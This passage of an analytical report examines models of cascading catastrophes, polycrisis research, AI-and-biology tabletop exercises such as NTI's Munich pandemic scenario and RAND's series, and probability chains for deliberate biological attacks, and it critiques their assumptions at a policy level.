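Undheim and Ahmad's written conclusions conflict on whether order matters. They say of the monster scenario that if enough large disasters happen close together, recovery fails "regardless of the exact sequence". Their conclusion says that cascading effects would be devastating if disasters struck close together "or in certain sequences". Both could be true if order matters for two disasters but not once five have overwhelmed everything. But five disasters can happen in 120 different orders, and the paper shows only one. Their examples of a bad sequence are really examples of overlapping events: an economic collapse during a costly climate catastrophe, and a governance collapse during rapid technological growth.

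The evidence on timing is no better. In the run about the collapse of globalisation, a drought destroys half of the world's food production around 2050 and energy reactors fail catastrophically in 2071. Undheim and Ahmad say that even "a staggered onset" eventually pushes the world towards collapse. If disasters two decades apart are enough, they don't need to be close together. This is probably because a rule allows almost no rebound in combined runs. If the world never recovers from the first disaster, the second does as much damage after twenty years as after two, so the rule largely removes the proximity effect that the runs were supposed to explore.

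Undheim and Ahmad also report that the most drastic effects appeared only when several catastrophes struck close together around the midpoint of the timeline. The midpoint is 2050, 25 years before the model ends, and they also look for a recovery within 25 years. A cluster in 2065 would have only ten years to unfold, so it might look milder just because the model ends in 2075. They leave it to future research to map how cascades depend on sequence, proximity and magnitude, so these three effects are best treated as hypotheses that the 2075 model has not tested.

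### How many catastrophes does it take?

Undheim and Ahmad give three answers to their main question, how many co-occurring hazards would put humanity on a path towards extinction.

| Place in the paper | Number | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract | 3 to 5 | A "modest interaction effect" |
| Discussion | 5 to 7 | Two co-occurring catastrophes "simply doubled the damage" |
| Conclusion | 2 or more | None stated |

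The middle answer is the number at which "severe impacts" begin, which is a slightly different outcome from the others. Its assumption is also ambiguous, because "doubled the damage" could mean that two disasters do twice the harm of one or twice the harm they would have done separately. The first reading, simple addition, seems more likely because Undheim and Ahmad contrast this assumption with one in which catastrophes have an exponential effect on each other. The model has only five disaster stories, so the sixth and seventh risks must be something else, perhaps single events such as the second leak, and no published run shows them.

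A short calculation shows how one set of disasters can produce all three answers. Suppose each catastrophe does 20 points of harm and a path towards extinction begins at 100 points. If the catastrophes don't interact, it takes five to reach 100. Now suppose each catastrophe after the first multiplies the total by *m*, so that *n* catastrophes do 20 × *n* × *m*^(*n*−1) points of harm. The table gives the smallest number of catastrophes that reaches 100 points when each does 20 points of harm, and when each does 15.

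| Multiplier *m* | Number needed at 20 points each | Number needed at 15 points each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no interaction) | 5 | 7 |
| 1.1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 2 |

The sizes and the 100-point line are arbitrary, chosen so that the first row would give five to seven. The changes in later rows come from the multiplier, and by the last row the size of each disaster hardly affects the count. The range of 1.1 to 1.3, which Undheim and Ahmad use in the monster scenario, gives three to five catastrophes, the same as the abstract. A count of two requires a much larger multiplier. This doesn't prove that they calculated their numbers this way, but it shows that the count depends mostly on how strongly the disasters are assumed to interact.

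The explanation is even simpler for the 2075 model, which switches from mild to severe at exactly two disasters because its makers included a rule that makes growth negative in every run that combines disasters.

Undheim and Ahmad take the result as evidence against one of their hypotheses, that a "plethora" of hazards would have to co-occur before human survival was threatened. But even the monster scenario, with all five disasters, stops short of extinction, which if anything fits the hypothesis they reject.

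Alexander and Pescaroli's (2021) slides on their work with London's emergency planners, *Understanding and Managing Cascading Disasters*, list a need to define "tipping points" for decisions among the preliminary results of a survey of 54 people. A threshold that changes from seven to two depending on the modeller's choice of multiplier can't meet that need.

### A food shock in a network

A simulation of a food shortage gives better evidence on how damage spreads. Naqvi and Monasterolo (2021), in *Assessing the cascading impacts of natural disasters*, built random networks of 80 places, half of which mainly produce food. The places trade goods, and people can move between them. A disaster such as a flood then cuts food output in one region by 40 to 80 per cent. Naqvi and Monasterolo ran each of five shock sizes on ten networks, 50 runs in all.

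The shock spreads because people react to it. Food prices rise in the flooded region and wages fall, so households move to neighbouring places. The newcomers push down wages there, which drives some people further away. Demand for food moves with them, and producers start selling where profits are higher, which deepens the shortage in the flooded region. Producers there can then earn more by selling elsewhere, so they raise wages to attract workers. This slows the migration, and prices and wages eventually settle.

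Larger shocks reduced average food consumption and made outcomes more volatile. The same 80 per cent shock led to very different patterns in different networks. It reached well-connected places near the disaster first and spread quickly from them, and it reached poorly connected places later. Those far from the disaster generally ended up with worse access to food, although the places nearest to it remained the most vulnerable a year later. Naqvi and Monasterolo measure vulnerability by comparing the cost of a minimum basket of food with local income, taking neighbouring places into account.

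Undheim and Ahmad cite this work when they introduce their three effects, but it only partly supports those effects. It is good evidence, within a simulation, that size matters. However, its distances are between places, while the proximity effect in the 2075 model is about time. Each run also has only one shock, so the simulation cannot show whether a second one would do more harm or whether order matters.

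The finding about networks could carry over to AI and biology. Two leaks of the same size could have very different consequences depending on how the nearby laboratories, hospitals and health agencies are connected, and a global index of GDP or trade cannot represent those connections. Naqvi and Monasterolo also warn that comparing the economy before a shock with the economy after it has settled would miss the hardship in between, and this applies to AI and biology too.

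The finding about distance is less likely to apply to AI and synthetic biology. A fixed loss of food is shared among more places as it spreads, but an infection multiplies. A software fault can reach every user of a system at once, however far apart they are.

### A scale for cascades

To study how a failure's size affects the outcome, researchers need a way to measure size. *A magnitude scale for cascading disasters* (Alexander, 2018) proposed a scale so that planners could compare events and apply the lessons of one to another. Undheim and Ahmad describe the scale as running from level 0 to level 4, but Alexander and Pescaroli's slides list a level 5.

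At level 0, an incident has no significant cascade. At level 2, limited chains of consequences reach a third stage. Level 3 requires at least one escalation point, a place where vulnerabilities overlap and an effect becomes a new source of harm. Level 5 is a catastrophe in which a major initial impact sets off long chains, some of which start further chains.

The top level of this scale, level 5, is open-ended and already covers "overwhelmingly complex consequences", so it would include all five of Undheim and Ahmad's scenarios. Their claim that any one of these scenarios would "blow" the scale "out of the water" can't be right. It would be fair to call the scale coarse, though, because level 5 also includes much smaller catastrophes.

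A more basic problem for testing magnitude effects is that the scale grades a disaster by how far its consequences spread, so a small fault that sets off a long cascade gets a high level. Finding that high-level disasters have longer cascades would therefore not show that larger initial failures cause them. Researchers need to measure the initial failure separately, for example by the number of people exposed in a leak or the number of hospitals using a faulty AI system, and could then use the scale to grade the outcome. Alexander leaves it to future work to develop a quantitative way of applying the scale, so for now two analysts might reasonably give the same event different levels.

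Escalation points are the more useful idea for AI and biology because they direct attention to the places where a contained accident could get worse, such as a single laboratory that does most of a region's diagnostic tests.

### Polycrisis research

Researchers have recently studied the same problem under the name "polycrisis". In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) define a global polycrisis as crises in several worldwide systems that affect one another and make humanity's prospects much worse. They add that the combined harms are usually greater than the sum of the separate ones. Because this is part of their definition rather than a finding, researchers still have to measure the interaction in each case.

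Their theory does make the claim about sequence more precise. It holds that a crisis begins when a fast trigger hits a system already weakened by a slow stress, so what matters is whether the stress has built up before the trigger arrives. The same leak might do little harm in a country with a well-staffed health service, and a great deal after ten years of cuts to that service.

Lawrence and colleagues describe three ways in which crises become linked, and order matters differently in each. In a domino effect, one crisis sets off the next, so order is essential. When crises share a common stress, neither causes the other, and swapping their order may change nothing. In a feedback, each crisis keeps making the other worse, so which one began probably matters less over time. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) accordingly uses one kind of diagram to place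 dominoes along a timeline and another to show feedbacks as loops.

Lawrence and colleagues also note that two systems in crisis would technically qualify as a polycrisis, but that analysts can handle a pair without the concept. Three or more systems are harder to analyze because the number of possible combinations grows rapidly. This is an argument for studying AI and biology as a pair before adding climate change, war and financial collapse.

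Other work offers notation more than evidence. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026) separates the dominant mechanisms of a crisis from the conditions that modify it. It writes a pandemic that disrupts politics and the economy as Crisis({Pol, Econ}, {Health}), and it treats AI-mediated decision-making as a modifier that changes what people can observe and how fast information travels. This is a sensible way to describe an AI fault that worsens an outbreak, but the notation uses sets, which have no order, so it can't distinguish a response failure before an outbreak from one after it. *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries* (2025) proposes a mathematical measure for comparing groups of crises and suggests that a comparison is fair only between groups with the same number of components. By a similar standard, comparing the 2075 model's two-disaster runs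 with its five-disaster run is a poor way to judge the effect of sequence.

The largest body of data comes from *Dynamics of the polycrisis* (Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues, 2025), which covers shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. A project summary from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, lists six types of shock: climate, conflict, economic, ecological, geophysical and technological. Shocks increasingly occurred together until about 2000, and combinations of climate, conflict and technological shocks were especially frequent. After 2000, co-occurrence levelled off or fell in all regions according to the paper's abstract, but rose in Asia according to the KTH summary.

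The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025) calls the clustering statistically significant and "a warning signal", and adds that colliding shocks can amplify one another. The clustering is evidence against models that treat disasters as independent. It doesn't establish amplification, because a count of shocks in the same country and period doesn't measure whether they did more harm together than they would have apart. A common cause, such as a weak government, could also produce the clustering. The trend since 2000 is also a reason not to assume that crises become more entangled every decade.

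### What is missing for AI and biology

Researchers who model natural hazards can check their work against real cascades. Newswise reports on one such network model, calibrated on the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake in New Zealand and the landslides that followed. Nobody appears to have documented a comparable case for AI and biology, in which an AI failure made an outbreak measurably worse, so any interaction multiplier for the two is currently a guess.

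Some of the inputs could be estimated without data from AI failures. Health agencies could estimate the recovery half-life for their own services from how long hospitals took to replace staff and supplies in past epidemics. They could then use it to judge how long a second shock remains especially dangerous.

The multiplier is harder to estimate, but it may be possible to work it out from the delay a failure causes. Cases can grow exponentially early in an outbreak. If they double every week, a failure that delays the response by *d* days multiplies the cases at the start of the response by 2^(*d*/7). A four-day delay gives a factor of about 1.5, the same as in the small model of order, and a two-week delay gives a factor of 4. The final harm won't necessarily grow in the same proportion, because people change their behaviour and outbreaks slow down. Still, a health agency could investigate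 how many days a particular fault would delay its response, but not the broader question of how much worse AI would make a pandemic.

To learn whether the order, timing and size of failures change the outcome, researchers would need agencies to record when their AI tools failed, how long officials took to notice and what they did in the meantime. Records of near misses would be valuable because disasters are rare. Researchers would also need a map of which laboratories, hospitals and agencies depend on the same AI systems. Without one, they can't tell whether a fault would affect one forecasting office or every office in a country at once.

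## What do tabletop exercises and expert workshops reveal?

Without a real case to study, several organisations have invented crises that involve both AI and biotechnology and asked people how they would respond. In a tabletop exercise, officials or experts discuss a fictional crisis that the organisers reveal in stages. In an expert workshop, specialists debate a risk directly, sometimes starting from a short scenario. Participants can spot problems that don't show up in a set of growth rates, such as two agencies that each expect the other to take charge. But it is easy to mistake what the scenario's writers put into it for something the participants found.

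### A fictional pandemic in Munich

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise on AI and biology at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the fifth in a series NTI has held with the conference. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the 2075 model, also paid for this exercise.

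Fourteen people took part, with NTI's chief executive, Ernest Moniz, and the former German ambassador Wolfgang Ischinger as co-chairs. They included the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, the director of a German military microbiology institute, a researcher from Tsinghua University and two people from Twist Bioscience, a company that sells synthetic DNA. Judging by their job titles, only the institute director worked for a government at the time. None came from a company that builds the most advanced AI models.

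In the story, an unusual enterovirus (a relative of the polio virus) breaks out in several cities of a fictional country, Ankovia. About a tenth of those infected become severely paralysed and can't breathe without a ventilator. An extremist group with trained virologists among its members engineered the virus with the help of biological AI models.

| Fictional date | Cases | Deaths | What the organisers revealed | What the participants discussed |
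| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | The virus has reached 13 countries and shows signs of engineering. No treatment or vaccine works. | How the virus differs from natural strains, and the lack of safeguards on biological AI models |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | Investigators identify the group and confirm that it used AI. Work on a vaccine begins, and AI speeds it up. | The risks and benefits of these models |
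| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | Distribution of a vaccine begins, and an international commission starts to investigate. | How to prevent future misuse |

The participants spent little of the exercise on the outbreak itself. In the last stage, they acted as members of the commission and recommended ways to stop others from misusing biological AI models. By then, 60 million people had died in the scenario, and the participants' decisions could not have prevented those deaths. The exercise was more a policy discussion prompted by an outbreak than a rehearsal of a pandemic response.

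### Where the 60 million deaths come from

Two specialists at the consultancy Deloitte built an epidemiological model for the exercise. Severance and colleagues publish the model's settings, which many organisers do not do, and these explain the death toll.

Each infected person infects 2.4 others on average. After 30 days, masks and social distancing cut this by 40 per cent, to 1.44, so the outbreak keeps growing. A 60 per cent cut would have brought it down to 0.96, and the outbreak would have shrunk from the second month. The modellers reasonably based the 40 per cent figure on experience with COVID-19, but the size of the pandemic depends on this assumption.

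The number of ventilators matters almost as much. In the model, 10 per cent of cases need one, 90 per cent of those patients seek treatment, and 95 per cent of the patients who get a ventilator survive. Everyone who needs a ventilator and doesn't get one dies. With enough ventilators for all who sought treatment, the share of cases ending in death would therefore be

0.10 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.0145

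At that rate, the same 857 million cases would eventually cause about 12 million deaths. The model includes about 658,000 ventilators worldwide, and each patient needs one for 28 days. So roughly 48 million of the 60 million deaths come from a shortage of equipment, which the participants' proposals for AI models would not solve.

No setting in the model represents AI, so the pandemic would have followed the same course if the group had engineered the virus without it. The help that AI gives to vaccine research is also hard to see in the numbers, because vaccination starts on day 400. In her introduction to Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues' *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), Jane Halton, who took part in the exercise, gives the real record for developing a COVID-19 vaccine as 326 days. The two counts may start at different points, but the fictional vaccine doesn't look like one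 that AI accelerated.

In the Munich story, misuse of AI leads to a biological disaster, but no AI system malfunctions or escapes control, and no AI fault hampers the response. Clade X, an exercise that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held in 2018, had a very similar plot without AI. In it, a group's scientists engineered a virus that killed 150 million people within a year. AI may make the Munich attack easier to believe, but the attack could be catastrophic without it.

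### What the Munich participants decided

No participant wanted to wait and see. They broadly agreed that bodies such as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, lack the expertise and speed to deal with AI. Even so, they had little interest in a new treaty and preferred that model developers lead in setting standards. The organisers then gave them six ways to prevent misuse of biological AI models and asked how effective and feasible each would be, and how much it would hinder useful science.

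| Measure | Participants' view |
| --- | --- |
| Managed access, in which users of riskier models must show a legitimate purpose | The most promising option: moderately to highly effective, feasible and unlikely to hold back science |
| Incentives, such as research grants that depend on good biosecurity | Supported, especially at national level |
| Automatic screening of what a model produces | Medium to high effectiveness but only medium feasibility. One participant said current tools "aren't very good" |
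| Codes of conduct | Easy to adopt, though several participants warned of "security theater" |
| Legal penalties and sanctions | Sharply divided, with doubts that countries would agree on enforcement |
| Limits on training data | The least support. Most would reject the idea or explore it only in narrow cases |

The participants may have rejected the last measure for the wrong reason. They objected that biological data are already available in countless public databases. But the organisers had defined the measure as covering data not yet public or not yet produced, and Severance and colleagues note that the group hardly discussed such data. Policymakers can therefore learn little from the low rating about the proposal as written.

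The choice of participants probably influenced the result too. Several praised the DNA synthesis industry, whose companies screen orders voluntarily, as a model of self-regulation for AI developers. Two of the 14 participants worked for a DNA synthesis company. They knew the practice better than anyone else there, and the praise may be deserved, but a group with more regulators might have been less impressed.

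Participants also disagreed about the threat. They generally thought that AI was lowering the barriers to biological weapons, but some stressed that attackers would still need materials, equipment and practical skill that a chatbot can't supply. They also disagreed about how much AI helps governments, with one participant arguing that states already have the experts they need and gain less from it. The scenario can't settle the dispute about barriers because its extremists had money and trained scientists from the start. It illustrates how AI might help experts do more damage, but doesn't show whether AI could turn an amateur into an expert.

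Severance and colleagues conclude that the scenario is "plausible". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, is more sceptical of such assessments. Pandora Report's *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026) summarises her argument that threat assessments often overestimate how far AI lowers the barriers and underestimate tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice. She also thinks they neglect how hard it is to join the stages of a weapons programme. Tabletop exercises are especially prone to this mistake because they start from the premise that the group succeeds, so participants never see it struggle.

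The four recommendations come from Severance and colleagues, who say that participants don't necessarily share them. They want governments, companies and philanthropists to fund research on safeguards; more countries to set up AI safety and security institutes that cover biology; an international platform to spread good practice; and wider use of AI in disease surveillance, vaccine development and intelligence. They cite the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI founded, as an example of a platform that deserves more support. Participants also saw a need for an international forum, but NTI would presumably have made this recommendation without the exercise.

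### Later exercises and workshops

NTI doesn't seem to have repeated the exercise in 2026. At that year's Munich conference, it held a discussion about modernising the Biological Weapons Convention and listed no tabletop exercise (NTI, 2026).

The closest successor came from RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, a pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants in the series play members of a National Security Council committee and recommend a course of action to the US president.

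This story is more of a cascade than the Munich one. It includes an accident, a pandemic and an arms race, so officials have to deal with at least two of the four dual-use failures together. RAND runs a scenario called Robot Insurgency as a separate exercise, so the participants apparently never faced an uncontrolled AI system and a pandemic at once.

Repeating the scenario ten times also let Shenk and colleagues see why groups responded differently to the same crisis. With a single run, they could not have distinguished a pattern from the influence of one persuasive speaker. They found that recommendations depended on a few judgements. Participants who disagreed about whether AI was a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats also disagreed about policy, as did those who differed on whether to restrict AI models or go after particular groups. The participants' top priority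 was better biological surveillance and early warning.

In June 2026, RAND, Brown University and the vaccine coalition CEPI held another exercise, in Kuala Lumpur, on whether the world could have a vaccine ready within 100 days. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues describe how 20 people, most of them officials, formed a defence group and a health group and spent a limited number of tokens on cards for measures such as shared laboratories or faster drug approval. AI appears on the cards as a tool for early warning and vaccine design, and it never fails or causes harm in the exercise.

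Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues acknowledge that the fictional scenario, the pre-selected cards and the tokens all shaped their findings, and that the cards may have steered discussion away from other options. Participants could propose their own "wildcard", which reduces this problem a little. Funding for vaccine research and manufacturing, which CEPI exists to provide, was among the highest priorities.

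Workshop scenarios usually have even less of a story. The National Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026) contains three, two about combining large biological datasets, for human health and for crops, and one about DNA synthesis. They are background briefings on the history of a technology, followed by discussion questions such as which laws govern it or where it will be in five years. In the briefings on biological data, AI helps scientists to analyse genes and proteins. Nothing goes wrong in any of the three, so they contain no failures that could interact.

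The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable it held in Washington in June 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. More than 50 experts discussed how AI changes biological risk. They distinguished between AI that spreads basic knowledge to more people and AI that lets experts attempt more. Both could make biological harm more likely, but the participants did not play out a crisis or follow any interaction between AI and biology through to its consequences.

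Roundtable participants complained mainly about the evidence. One pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used AI models from 2022. The federation itself writes that many of the most consequential risk pathways "remain speculative". Reports on scenarios such as a fictional pandemic that kills 60 million people rarely include that caution.

A background paper for the roundtable, by Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, mentions that AI-generated false alarms about a biological attack could cause confusion in a crisis. None of the exercises explored this possible cascade. The federation gives the real example of BioWatch, a US system for detecting biological attacks on cities, which produced so many false positives from natural microbes that people lost trust in it. If AI produced many more false alarms, officials might react slowly to a real outbreak.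 An exercise could test this fairly easily.

| Event | What AI does | Do AI and biology interact? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NTI and Munich, 2025 | Helps extremists engineer a virus and helps scientists make a vaccine | Yes, but only before the release and in vaccine research |
| RAND, 2026 | Generates a virus that escapes by accident | Yes, and a race for similar weapons is part of the same crisis |
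| CEPI, RAND and Brown, 2026 | Appears among the tools that participants can fund | No, AI is only a possible remedy |
| National Academies workshops | Analyses biological data | Only as a research tool, and nothing fails |
| Federation of American Scientists roundtable, 2025 | Is the subject of discussion | Yes in the discussion, but not in a played scenario |

### What an exercise can find

Exercises are good at exposing gaps in authority, communication and supplies because participants have to say who would act and with what. An earlier NTI exercise, about an outbreak in the fictional country of Vestia, revealed major gaps in coordination and information sharing between health and security officials. Experts also disagreed about whether the United Nations needed a permanent coordinator for such emergencies. This disagreement was a real finding because, unlike the outbreak, it was not part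 of the organisers' script.

A tabletop exercise can't show that the cascade in its script would happen. If an exercise begins with an AI-designed virus escaping from a laboratory, the organisers have already written in the link between AI and the leak. Participants can say whether the link looks believable, and specialists may notice a step that couldn't happen. Participants can occasionally add a link of their own, for example when two groups ask for the same ventilators, but only if the organisers leave them enough freedom to affect what comes next.

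A tabletop exercise doesn't show how likely its scenario is. If ten runs all end in a pandemic, that isn't evidence that a pandemic is likely, because the outbreak was part of the scenario from the start. To estimate that probability, researchers have to survey experts or work out the chance of each step.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of students to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in the following year that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group to estimate the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the average estimate was 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood, and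 2.2 per cent for a flood from any cause.

Psychologists call this the conjunction effect. People judge a combination of events more likely than one of its parts, usually because the combination makes a better story. Experts do this too. At a forecasting conference, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to rate the likelihood of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US-Soviet relations, and another group to rate the likelihood of the break alone. The first group rated the combination more than three times as likely as the second group rated the break.

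Both examples are small cascades, in which the first event explains the second. The Munich exercise had the same structure but many more details, including a named extremist group, a motive, exact case numbers and fictional news videos. NTI didn't ask participants for probabilities, and several assumed the scenario was unlikely, so there is no proof that the story misled them. Organisers could check by asking participants to estimate the probability of the general outcome, such as a pandemic that kills 50 million people, before and after hearing the story. If the estimate rises and the story contained no new evidence, the storytelling probably caused the increase.

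### What exercises achieved before COVID-19

Three American exercises in the two years before COVID-19 offer a rough test of whether exercises change decisions. None of them was about AI.

Clade X took place in Washington in May 2018. PreventionWeb reports that its organisers set six goals for the United States afterwards, including the ability to produce new vaccines and drugs within months and a strong system for global health security. That same month, the White House dissolved the National Security Council's pandemic office and moved its staff to other units. The decision came too early to be a response to Clade X, and the administration didn't reverse it before COVID-19.

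The Event 201 exercise took place in New York on 18 October 2019. Johns Hopkins ran it with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, and its scenario was a coronavirus pandemic that killed 65 million people in 18 months. China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia less than eleven weeks later, so governments had almost no time to act on the recommendations, which included larger international stockpiles of medical supplies. In January 2020, Johns Hopkins had to explain publicly that the exercise had not been a prediction. Conspiracy theorists claimed that the organisers had planned the real pandemic, and organisers should probably consider this risk of realistic scenarios more often.

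Crimson Contagion is the most informative of the three because agencies practised their own jobs. The US Department of Health and Human Services ran it from January to August 2019 with other federal departments, 12 states and many hospitals. In the scenario, an influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. A draft government report from that October described confusion over which federal agency was in charge, states that didn't know how to request equipment, and too little domestic capacity to make masks and ventilators. The *New York Times* made the report public in March 2020.

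All of these problems returned within months, when COVID-19 arrived. The national stockpile held only about one per cent of the respirator masks that officials expected a severe pandemic to require. The White House told the *Times* that it had responded to the exercise with an executive order in September 2019 to improve influenza vaccines. That order addressed the virus in the exercise, but the gaps that would have mattered in almost any pandemic remained.

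Event 201 simulated a coronavirus pandemic but had little chance to help in 2020, whereas Crimson Contagion exposed weaknesses that mattered that year even though it simulated influenza. This supports the view that an exercise can be useful without predicting anything. But somebody has to pay to fix the weaknesses it exposes, and four months may be too short for a government to rebuild its stockpile. We can't tell from the record what would have happened without the exercises. Officials who had met at one may well have worked together better in 2020, but nobody has measured that.

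### Is rehearsal worth it without prediction?

Defenders of exercises say that they were never meant to predict events. A fire drill is useful even though nobody expects a fire that afternoon. In CEPI's *Korea runs landmark pandemic simulation exercise to strengthen outbreak readiness*, the head of South Korea's disease control agency describes a joint exercise as a chance to review how the country would approve vaccines and run clinical trials in an emergency. EMPHNET's *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies* reports that the World Health Organization's director-general said its Exercise Polaris II had built trust and strengthened connections across borders. These are organisers praising their own events, but the benefits they describe are believable and don't depend on how likely the fictional outbreak was.

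There is some evidence of practical change on a smaller scale. *Use of a Pathogen X tabletop exercise* (2025) describes how a research network used participants' feedback to improve its own plans for research during an outbreak. The people who found the problems could also fix them, whereas the participants in Munich mostly recommended actions for governments and AI developers to take.

Research on scenario planning is less conclusive than the method's popularity suggests. *Types of scenario planning and their effectiveness* (Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette, 2023) is a review of earlier reviews. The term "scenario planning" covers several methods, from company strategy workshops to statistical models, so a benefit found with one may not hold for another. Participants' opinions are also weak evidence, because people who have spent a day on an exercise tend to think it was worthwhile. It would be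 better to list the gaps an exercise exposed and check two years later how many remain.

Organisers could also use an AI and biology exercise to measure how much a faulty forecasting tool delays an outbreak response. Two groups of health officials could manage the same fictional outbreak, with one group relying on a tool that gives wrong numbers. The organisers would count the days each group took to respond, and modellers could use the difference to estimate an interaction multiplier instead of guessing one. The real delay would probably be longer, because people in an exercise expect something to go wrong.

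## Can a chain of AI and biological failures be given a probability?

Analysts can't calculate this probability from past cases because there are no recorded cases of AI and biological failures combining. Instead, they usually use a risk chain, a model in which an event happens only if every step in a series succeeds. They estimate the chance of success at each step and multiply the estimates. The accuracy of the result depends on the list of steps and the estimates. The best-known chains for biology mainly model deliberate attacks, so they help little with leaks or unaligned AI.

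### Many weak actors or a few powerful ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple chain to find out whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few with a lot. In their model an actor must succeed at all *n* steps between intent and event. If the chances of success are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of the whole event is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

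Each actor has a level of power, *x*, which roughly means resources and skill. The chance of success at a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. The standard curve of this kind is

*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − *x*₀)))

where *x*₀ is the power that gives an even chance of success. Well below *x*₀ an actor almost always fails, and well above it an actor almost always succeeds. Sandberg and Nelson also assume that power follows a power law, which means that every doubling of power reduces the number of actors by the same factor. Weak actors therefore vastly outnumber powerful ones such as states.

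If all the steps are equally hard, the chance that a successful actor had power *x* is proportional to

(number of actors with power *x*) × *p*(*x*)^*n*

The first term falls and the second grows as an actor's power rises. Because the second term has *n* as its exponent, each extra step adds to powerful actors' advantage. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that if an event happened, the likely culprit would be a very powerful actor, even though weaker ones are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

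In an invented example, 1,000 weak actors each have a 0.3 chance of success at every step, and one powerful actor has a 0.9 chance at every step. Everyone tries once.

| Steps | Expected successes by the 1,000 weak actors | Expected successes by the powerful actor | Chance that a given success is the powerful actor's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90 | 0.81 | 1% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 0.66 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 42% |
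| 8 | 0.066 | 0.43 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.35 | 98% |

The last column shows who is likely to be responsible, not how likely the event is. Reducing the number of steps from ten to two changes the likely culprit, but it also raises the expected number of successes from about 0.35 to about 91. That increase should probably matter more to a policymaker than the change in culprit.

### When one step is much harder than the rest

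If a chain has six steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the chance of completing it is 1.6 per cent. If an AI system raises the chance of success at every step by a fifth, to 0.6, the chance of completing the chain roughly triples, to 4.7 per cent. Giving every step the same chance simplifies the mathematics, but real steps are unlikely to be equal.

Now suppose that one of the six steps has a 0.01 chance of success and AI doesn't help with it. Improving the other five from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the total by about two and a half, but only from 0.03 to 0.08 per cent. If AI instead left the five easier steps alone and raised the hard one from 0.01 to 0.1, the total would rise tenfold. An analyst therefore needs to know which step AI makes easier, because an average improvement across all six can be badly misleading.

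Sandberg and Nelson's model implies that when the steps in a chain are unequal, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague argues that, at least for an attack with global consequences, one late step is much harder than the rest. It depends on how the outside world behaves, which nobody can calculate in advance from a design. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it.

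If Montague is right, only a well-resourced actor who intends harm could cause a catastrophe on that scale with something new. Advances in AI wouldn't change this much, because what is missing is real-world data. He compares working without that data to solving *Y* = *X* + 7 with no other information, which even a superintelligent AI couldn't do. He concludes that governments should use their intelligence services to look for large hostile programmes, and worry less about controlling what thousands of ordinary biologists can obtain.

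Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says argued that people with few resources pose most of the danger. But in their abstract they say the reverse about long chains, so the two papers agree more than he suggests. They differ over what happens as technology improves. Sandberg and Nelson expect weak actors to catch up if steps disappear, while Montague thinks the hard step will keep them out however easy the others become.

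He bases his estimate of the difficulty on reasoning about ecosystems and acknowledges that empirical data are lacking. There are also too few historical cases to settle the matter. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, which she says makes it very hard to tell whether people are stopped by a lack of knowledge or by something else. His argument covers only new agents with global effects, so it is no reason to dismiss smaller attacks or an accident with an existing disease.

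### Adding AI to the chain

A risk estimate needs consequences as well as a probability. In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, Walsh (2024) describes each risk as a set containing a scenario *S*, its probability *P* and its consequence *C*. He then writes a parallel set for the same scenario with AI in it.

| | Scenario | Probability | Consequence |
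| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | *S*ᵢ | *P*ᵢ | *C*ᵢ |
| With AI | *S*ₐᵢ | *P*ₐᵢ | *C*ₐᵢ |

AI increases the risk if it raises the probability or the consequence and the other doesn't fall by more. Walsh divides each scenario into five steps, from the first idea to the attack, and keeps the same five in both rows. In June 2024, he thought AI tools were not mature enough to replace a step reliably or make a later one unnecessary, so AI could change the probabilities in the chain but not its length. That judgement needs regular review because AI agents now carry out long strings of tasks, and shorter chains let weak actors overtake powerful ones.

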